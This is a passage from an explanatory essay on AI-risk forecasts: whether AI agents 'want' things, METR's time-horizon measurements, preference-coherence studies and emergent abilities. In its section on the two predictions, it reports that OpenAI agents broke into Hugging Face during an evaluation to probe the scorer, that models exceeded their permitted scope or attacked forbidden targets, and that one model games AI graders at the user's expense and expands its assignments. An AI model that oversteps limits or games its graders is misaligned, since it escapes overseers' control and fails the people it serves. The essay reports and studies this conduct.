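Christiano replied that being good at planning is different from having a goal. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" To find out whether it wants X, you have to ask it the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it is only good at predicting the consequences of actions, and people can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. He said arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger sense of wanting, in which people can't control or test what a system wants in this way. In his view, Soares defined wanting so broadly that a prompted language model already qualified, then drew conclusions that hold only for the stronger sense.

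He also thought the evidence was already going against Soares, because AI was getting better at long tasks without showing the worrying kind of wants. He asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. Another participant offered a test that Soares had proposed in a different discussion, in which a model would be trained only on text from before 1990 to see whether it could invent later researchers' ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. This would test original thought, but it is unclear what it would show about wanting.

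Another sceptic described how a system might complete a six-month project without caring about its outcome. A person reviews the AI's actions an hour at a time and rates how well they seem to serve the project. Training teaches the AI to take actions the reviewer will rate highly, so it might never come to care about what happens in the sixth month. Companies work a bit like this when a manager with long-term plans directs employees who think only about this week. Someone objected that the employees still want to please their bosses. The sceptic's side agreed, but replied that this desire doesn't need to be long-term, and that the danger depends greatly on whether it is.

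A defender of Soares thought the two sides were answering different questions. The defender argued that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want might be very safe, but it still wants something. Soares had claimed that skill at long tasks correlates with wanting, which leaves open whether people can see and choose what the AI wants. The defender had a lot of hope for keeping those wants visible by building systems whose written reasoning accurately shows what they are trying to do.

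This reply makes Soares's claim easier to defend but less alarming. If pursuing an assigned goal counts as wanting, an AI that finishes long tasks wants things almost by definition. The danger then comes from his further claim that the AI will pursue something other than what people asked for. Human evolution is the only evidence the essay gives for that claim.

Christiano expected more capable systems to want things. He thought a system that earned high reward in many different contexts would be particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably came with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and didn't think it had much to do with long tasks.

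### A forecast about novels

Another commenter made the most specific prediction in the discussion, that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be either blinded human raters or language models that mostly agreed with human raters. If AI could do this, the commenter was 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that both predictions would come true.

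The commenter expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolding (software that prompts a model to plan, act, criticise its work and repeat), while the model itself remained a tool. The commenter admitted having no definition of "tool-like" that the other side would accept. One reply compared the difference between a tool and an agent to the difference between non-living and living matter, and said that many scientific discoveries would be needed before anyone could make precise predictions about it. The commenter asked how, in that case, Soares could tell that GPT *didn't* want things, and suggested settling a bet by polling AI researchers.

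A third participant proposed a partial definition of a tool as something with no unconditional preferences about the world, meaning preferences that would hold whatever anyone asked it to do. A calculator, for example, reliably produces the right answer but has no preferences about anything outside the calculation. The participant added that a system built around such a tool can still have unconditional preferences. A harmless model might therefore run inside a scaffold that steers the world forcefully, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this.

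The sceptics also described what would weaken their case. In 2023, people wrote the prompts and scaffolds that made language models pursue goals, and could read the intermediate goals in plain English. One sceptic said this safeguard would disappear if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from it. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it among the "big bets" behind the model but doesn't state how much of the model's power comes from it, so we don't know how much weaker the safeguard is.

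### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of skill at long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. In a simple form, the curve is

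p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, 80% on a 3-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 3 hours.

The readings below for released models are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

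| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | measured before general release | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

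The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is extremely noisy. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure were 5 hours and 3.5 months if it were 66. Growth was fast in either case, but we can't tell from these data whether it sped up in early 2026.

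The measure is now running out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, because an agent has to fail at enough tasks for the curve to show its limit. In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they weren't robust. By November it had published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

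### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a computer can check. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, the tasks differ from real work in that they involve no other agents and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group, and concludes that it is hard to say what the graph shows at all.

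If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the trend.

His complaint about unrealistic tasks matters more here. Soares argues that agents need to want things because the world is large, partly hidden and full of unexpected obstacles, and METR's tasks leave much of this out. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. The horizon therefore tests a weaker version of Soares's claim.

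Results outside software are mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. At 80% success, the length of task AI could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if the gap lasts, persistence on tidy tasks will be a poor guide to persistence in ordinary work.

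### Why a long horizon is evidence of persistence

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. But METR chooses tasks that don't split easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

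An agent can't complete long tasks without some persistence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is close to what Soares means by returning to a target. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on the software test SWE-bench. The result is preliminary, and the correlation could also arise if better models were better at both tests.

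Success at long tasks also depends on ordinary skill. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third, failed all six at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed only because it lost its way at random, with a 50% chance on every attempt, it would fail all six attempts at only 1 task in 64. It seems to have lacked some ability that the failed third required, and more persistence wouldn't have supplied it. Small gains in reliability can also lengthen a horizon sharply, so a 180-fold increase doesn't mean that agents have become 180 times as persistent.

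An agent's time horizon is almost no evidence of whether it has goals that persist across situations. METR gives the agent a target, scores the result and starts the next attempt afresh. An agent that adopts each task it receives and then drops it would have the same time horizon as one that does the tasks equally well because good results help it towards some private aim. To distinguish them, someone would have to watch what stays constant when the assignment changes, or what they do when the assignment conflicts with the private aim.

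Human goals suggest that many kinds of agent are possible between those two. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay observed that many of our wants form and dissolve without any effort to preserve them. In an ideal economy, an apple pie business opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, and nobody becomes devoted to keeping it open. An AI might likewise pursue a goal energetically for months and then let it go.

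### How the two predictions have fared

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

The incident fits Soares's picture because the agents didn't stop at the limits of the evaluation and seem to have been after something other than what people had asked for. It fits Christiano's picture at least as well, since he expected systems to want reward or something closely tied to it, and the workings of a scorer are very closely tied to it. But this was a single evaluation, so it can't show that the agents would have pursued the same thing in unrelated work.

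OpenAI then built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. On this evidence, developers can make a model more capable while making it less willing to override limits. But The Next Web reported that in UK government simulations, an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's result may therefore show only that Astra learned to behave well in situations like the original incident.

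Soares's correlation between success at long tasks and wanting has held. As the tasks agents could complete grew from minutes to hours long, agents got better at recovering from mistakes and returning to their assigned targets, which is what he means by wanting. This supports his view only modestly, because his definition nearly guarantees the correlation. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to his claim that the real target will differ from the intended one, but the growth in task length gives none.

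The commenter's general prediction has also held so far. Agents now do tasks that take a human expert a working day, and neither METR's measurements nor the incident shows agents carrying a goal from one assignment to the next. But researchers have no reliable way to look for such goals, so not finding them is only weak evidence that agents lack them. The more precise forecast about novels is harder to judge, because results on software tasks don't show whether AI novels are better than those in a bookshop, and the two sides never agreed on what would make an AI that writes them a mere tool.

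A general drive for high scores would be the most likely exception. If a model tried to please whatever was grading it in programming, research and correspondence, even when the user wanted something else, it would have the kind of cross-situational goal Christiano expected. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 model, contains hints of this. The reviewer found that the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, often at the expense of what the user meant, and that it tended to expand its assignments. This is one user's impression, and the model might instead have learned many separate tricks for pleasing graders. Testing it with a grader that rewarded something unfamiliar would help distinguish the two explanations, because the old tricks would stop working and a model pursuing high scores would look for new ones.

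## Whether language models' preferences grow more consistent with scale

A model that pursued one goal across all its tasks would presumably rank outcomes similarly in all of them. A consistent ranking wouldn't prove that the model had such a goal, since a restaurant guide can rank consistently without pursuing anything, but an inconsistent ranking would be evidence against it. Researchers test for a consistent ranking by asking a model to choose between pairs of outcomes. This measures preference coherence, not error-incoherence.

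The best-known result comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which found that larger language models have more consistent preferences and concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Two papers from June 2026 challenge different parts of that conclusion.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. In some the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, and in others global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested a sample, concentrating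 on pairs that the model seemed to value about equally, based on its earlier answers.

They report results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They plot each measure of coherence against the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rather than its parameter count, which companies often keep secret.

The first measure is a stand-in for completeness. A forced choice always produces an answer, so the researchers measured how confidently a model favoured one outcome across repeated trials and both orders of the options. Larger models were more decisive. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers therefore interpreted always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference,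 and averaging over both orders made their predictions of other choices more accurate.

To measure transitivity, they drew three outcomes at random and calculated the chance that the model's choices between them would form a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the chance was below 1%.

The third measure is how well a utility function predicts the model's choices. Real answers vary, so the researchers used a random-utility model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. It treats each choice as if the language model drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one. The chance of choosing x over y is then

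P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the number in the brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model chooses x about 76% of the time. If both spreads are only 0.5, it chooses x about 92% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and spreads to a model's answers and counted how often the result predicted choices they had held back. Accuracy rose steadily with scale.

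The researchers also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. The larger the model, the closer the utility of a gamble came to the expected utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same across seven languages and when the question came after a long software repair task. The stability after the repair task is some evidence that the models' stated preferences persist from one context to another.

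### One noisy ranking or several

The random-utility model assumes that noisy choices reflect a single underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant inconsistencies remained when the wording and order were fixed.

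A model's answers may mix several rankings, each consistent by itself. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences then form a cycle, as a group's can in the voting paradox even when each voter's ranking is consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

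The general test used by Chawla and colleagues doesn't quite refute *Utility Engineering*, because it assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, while Mazeika's team let the noise differ between items. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula gives A a 92% chance against B, but only a 74% chance against the lower-ranked C. Those figures would violate the condition that Chawla and colleagues test, even though they come from a single ranking. But a cycle of majority choices, like the one with the athlete, can't come from a single ranking in either model.

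Several rankings don't necessarily mean several value systems, either. City populations are a matter of fact, yet the best fit for OLMo 3 7B's answers about them used the equivalent of almost five rankings. The best fit for Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the accident dilemmas but about three for the jokes. The seven models also had at most 35 billion parameters and compared items of the same kind, such as two jokes. So cycles could still be rare when a much larger model chooses between very different outcomes.

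### The shape of the trend

Mazeika and colleagues write that the fit to a utility function "steadily increases" with scale and that cycles decrease "sharply". The second phrase suggests a threshold, but steadily strengthening preferences would produce the same pattern. Take three outcomes with equally spaced means and spreads of 1, and suppose that the model draws new utilities for every choice. As the gap between neighbouring means grows, the formula gives these rates:

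| Gap between neighbouring means | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.8% |

Each step adds the same amount to the strength of the preferences, and nothing new appears at any point. The published plot also shows cycles on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 10% to 1% takes up as much space as a fall from 1% to 0.1%.

Another problem is that MMLU scores, plotted on the horizontal axis, can't exceed 100%. A large improvement in a strong model therefore moves it only slightly to the right, which makes any trend look steeper at that end. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) avoided MMLU in *AI Revealed Preferences* because many of their 20 models had nearly reached its ceiling. They used a broader index of capability, on which their models scored from 12 to 57. Cycles still became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose, so the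 trend doesn't depend on one test or one list of outcomes.

Twenty-odd models are enough to make one enormous jump unlikely, but too few to rule out a smaller one. The models come from different companies and differ in training data and methods, which scatters the results. Comparing sizes within one family would reduce this scatter, but could still miss a sudden change. The Qwen2.5 models in *Utility Engineering* came in seven sizes, each about two or three times as large as the last, so a change within a single doubling could fall between two of them. Neither study followed preferences through a training run, so while the evidence fits steady growth across models, it can't show whether each model acquired its preferences gradually.

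### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

One philosophical objection is that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that real values should also extend to new cases. For example, if you prefer A to B, you should normally still prefer A after it improves.

The researchers took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from a deep depression to a brief slowdown. People reviewed the ladders and revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether the steps went from worse to better. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

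The researchers compared each step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The score is the percentage of these 3,000 curves per model that pass. It averaged 59.5% over 16 set-ups, and the highest was 80.1%. Six models took the test both with and without written reasoning:

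| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But only the GPT-5.4 family gained much from reasoning. Nemotron and Opus gained a few points and GLM lost almost nine, so it is too early to say that reasoning generally makes preferences more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size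 hard to isolate.

Despite their low scores, the models did not choose at random. When the researchers asked them to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A rising curve also fitted most of the win rates closely. The test is strict because a curve fails if even one of its six steps goes down, and a single changed answer in twenty can cause that. If each step had the same independent chance of passing, an average score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps passed. This strictness is one reason a model can often fail the ladder test and still produce few cycles on a list of very different outcomes.

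The test would also pass a model that always chose the fixed statement, however good the alternative became, because all seven of its win rates would be zero. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat, and its answers showed a statistically clear trend less often than any other model's. Its score may therefore be high partly because its choices changed little as the alternative improved. Opus also wrote the ladders, which could have raised its score.

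Scores varied by topic. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for life and species and 43% for religion, though only four ladders covered life and species and only one covered religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do worst where their training text contains real disagreement. Their main worry about the test is that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart, which would make some of the apparent failures faults in the ladders. They also varied only one property at a time, whereas real choices often involve several.

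The result weakens the claim that models acquire values that extend reliably to new cases as they become more capable. It doesn't overturn the finding about cycles, because it measures something harder and most of its evidence about model size comes from three models.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes might have no effect on how a model behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work.

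They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. First they repeated the forced-choice procedure on outcomes such as saving a certain number of people or animals, or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the models had coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering*'s sense.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers paired prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes.

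Across 8,400 pairs, the writing with the preferred reward won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have written better. Adding an appeal to make a serious effort produced versions that won 76.8% of the time and improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. But the preferred rewards didn't beat the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment either. Widening the gap in utility between the two rewards made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives had no visible effect.

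Harmful rewards did change the writing. Excluding outright refusals, text written when winning would fund something harmful beat text written with no stated reward only 40.5% of the time. The models' output can therefore depend on what their success would bring about. But developers had probably trained the models to oppose the causes the researchers chose, so the effect may be a milder form of refusal rather than a sign that a general ranking of outcomes guides the work.

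Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of motivation in other contexts, and that a disturbing preference in a forced-choice test isn't necessarily a safety problem. They acknowledge that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that models might pursue preferences in settings or towards outcomes the study didn't cover. A simpler possible explanation for the result is that the models treated the sponsor's promise as part of a writing exercise rather than a real consequence. If so, the result doesn't show how they would act if they believed something was at stake.

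### From answers to actions

Other experiments have found stronger links between preference and behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. Wang and colleagues had models choose which question to answer, which professional job to start, or whether to do a shorter or longer version of a task, and then made them do what they chose. The models strongly preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and more capable models were more likely to avoid long stretches of tedious work such as alphabetical sorting.

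These results are consistent with the failed rewards, because the models faced different decisions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, a preference only had to determine which of two tasks the model did. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the task was already fixed, and the preference had to make the model work harder for a result outside the conversation. A person can likewise prefer gardening to filing without caring what happens to the garden. Arguments about dangerous AI mostly concern preferences about outcomes in the world, and Zhou and Ackerman found no link between those preferences and effort.

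Stated preferences about other people may not carry over to action either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in standard preference tests with their moves in strategic games. In the tests, the models gave noticeably more weight to their partner's earnings and to the environment than they did in the games.

Even in simple choices, a model can rank options consistently while the strength of its preferences varies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect transitivity in economic choices but shifting intensities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. When six models estimated a person's preferences in numbers, such as how much the person would pay for an item, no single utility function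 could reproduce the estimates. The strength of a preference affects which gambles are worth taking, even though it doesn't matter for avoiding cycles. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1 and you can swap it for a coin toss that gives you either an orange or nothing. If an orange is worth 2.5, the toss is worth 1.25 and you should accept. If it is worth 1.5, the toss is worth 0.75 and you should refuse, though you prefer oranges to apples in both cases.

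The three main studies measured different things, so their findings can all be right. More capable models give more consistent answers about a fixed list of outcomes, and Wang and colleagues found the same trend when models had to act on their choices. This is evidence against the strongest form of the third forecast, that preferences grow messier as models improve. Scale has so far had no clear effect on whether a model's values extend to new cases, which is a harder test than consistency. It is harder still for values to drive a model to act, because a ranking could extend perfectly to every new outcome and still give the model no reason to exert itself. Zhou and Ackerman found no such drive in any of their seven models, but they didn't compare a range of sizes within one family, so their experiment is little evidence of whether it would appear gradually or suddenly.

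## Whether abilities appear in jumps or along smooth curves

Researchers know much more about how abilities emerge than about how models might come to act on their preferences. They have plotted scores on hundreds of tests against model size, and since 2022 they have argued about whether the jumps in those plots are real.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion.

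A model's failure at a task also proved to be a poor predictor of how a larger model would do. In a test of whether models understand a word in context, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

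In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability

p^L

A model that gets each digit right half the time gets 3% of five-digit answers right. At 70% per digit it gets 17%, and at 90% it gets 59%. The skill grows steadily while the score stays near zero and then shoots up. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because on 20 questions the first model would more likely than not score zero.

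Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for each correct digit, and the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities on a list of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

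Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could disguise steady improvement as a jump. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. But a multiple-choice score has a cut-off too, since it doesn't reflect whether the model gave the right option a probability of 5% or 45%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses those probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

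The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it follows a smooth curve under a finer measure. The answer depends on what the score is for. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it shows progress early, but strict scoring better measures what a model can do for its users, since a sum with even one wrong digit is incorrect.

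### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested saved copies of models on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some but not all reported jumps.

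*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. The researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained many copies from different random seeds, which determine a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned to add the longer numbers and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

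As the networks grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. But each model either learns a skill or doesn't, so a company that trains only one model at each size can see a sudden jump. If the chance of learning the skill is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after, the company will probably see a sudden success at one of those sizes. Another company using different random seeds may see it at a different size.

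Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. When they varied the depth of the networks, successful copies first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most copies succeeded. A researcher who trained only one network at each depth could easily have overestimated the minimum depth.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomized the last part of each and trained 80 copies further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. But the main difference between the two groups was whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a much simpler skill than knowing the answers.

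The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar middle position. It says specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. In its example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so a plot of ability against model size would not have predicted it.

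### Small errors over long tasks

The formula for digits also applies to tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate H, the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

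H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to 0.5 gives the length it completes half the time.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though it adds less than one percentage point to a test of single steps, where progress would seem to have almost stopped. METR's time horizons can therefore grow without any sudden gain in the underlying skill. If the error rate per step halves every few months, the length of task a model can complete doubles in the same time.

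An ability that improves smoothly can still cause abrupt changes in how an agent is used. Suppose a firm pays $10 each time an agent attempts a 100-step job, and a success, which requires getting every step right, is worth $20. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, an average attempt brings in $7.32, so the firm doesn't use it. At 99.5%, an average attempt brings in $12.12, so the firm gives the agent every such job it has. A fraud that fails if any one of its 100 steps goes wrong would become practical just as abruptly.

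These thresholds depend on the job as well as the model. If a success were worth $30, the agent would already have been worth using at 0.99. People can also move a threshold by checking the work halfway, which turns one 100-step task into two 50-step tasks.

### Where the independence assumption fails

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how well a curve of this kind describes real agents. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as the formula predicts. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. The formula is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it misses some sudden drops in success.

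Sinha and colleagues found that one mistake can lead to others. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

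To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but even models with over 200 billion parameters did worse after seeing what looked like their own mistakes. Similarly, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, models given a record of a drifting agent often drifted as well.

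Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four steps, while R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made roughly one error in 9,800 steps and Sonnet one in 1,900. Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, though, and Sinha and colleagues say success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for success at real long tasks.

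The formula underestimates an agent's success when the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and fixes nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one that succeeds at 99.9%. Fixing those errors raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. An agent that learns to check its work could therefore seem to acquire a new ability suddenly.

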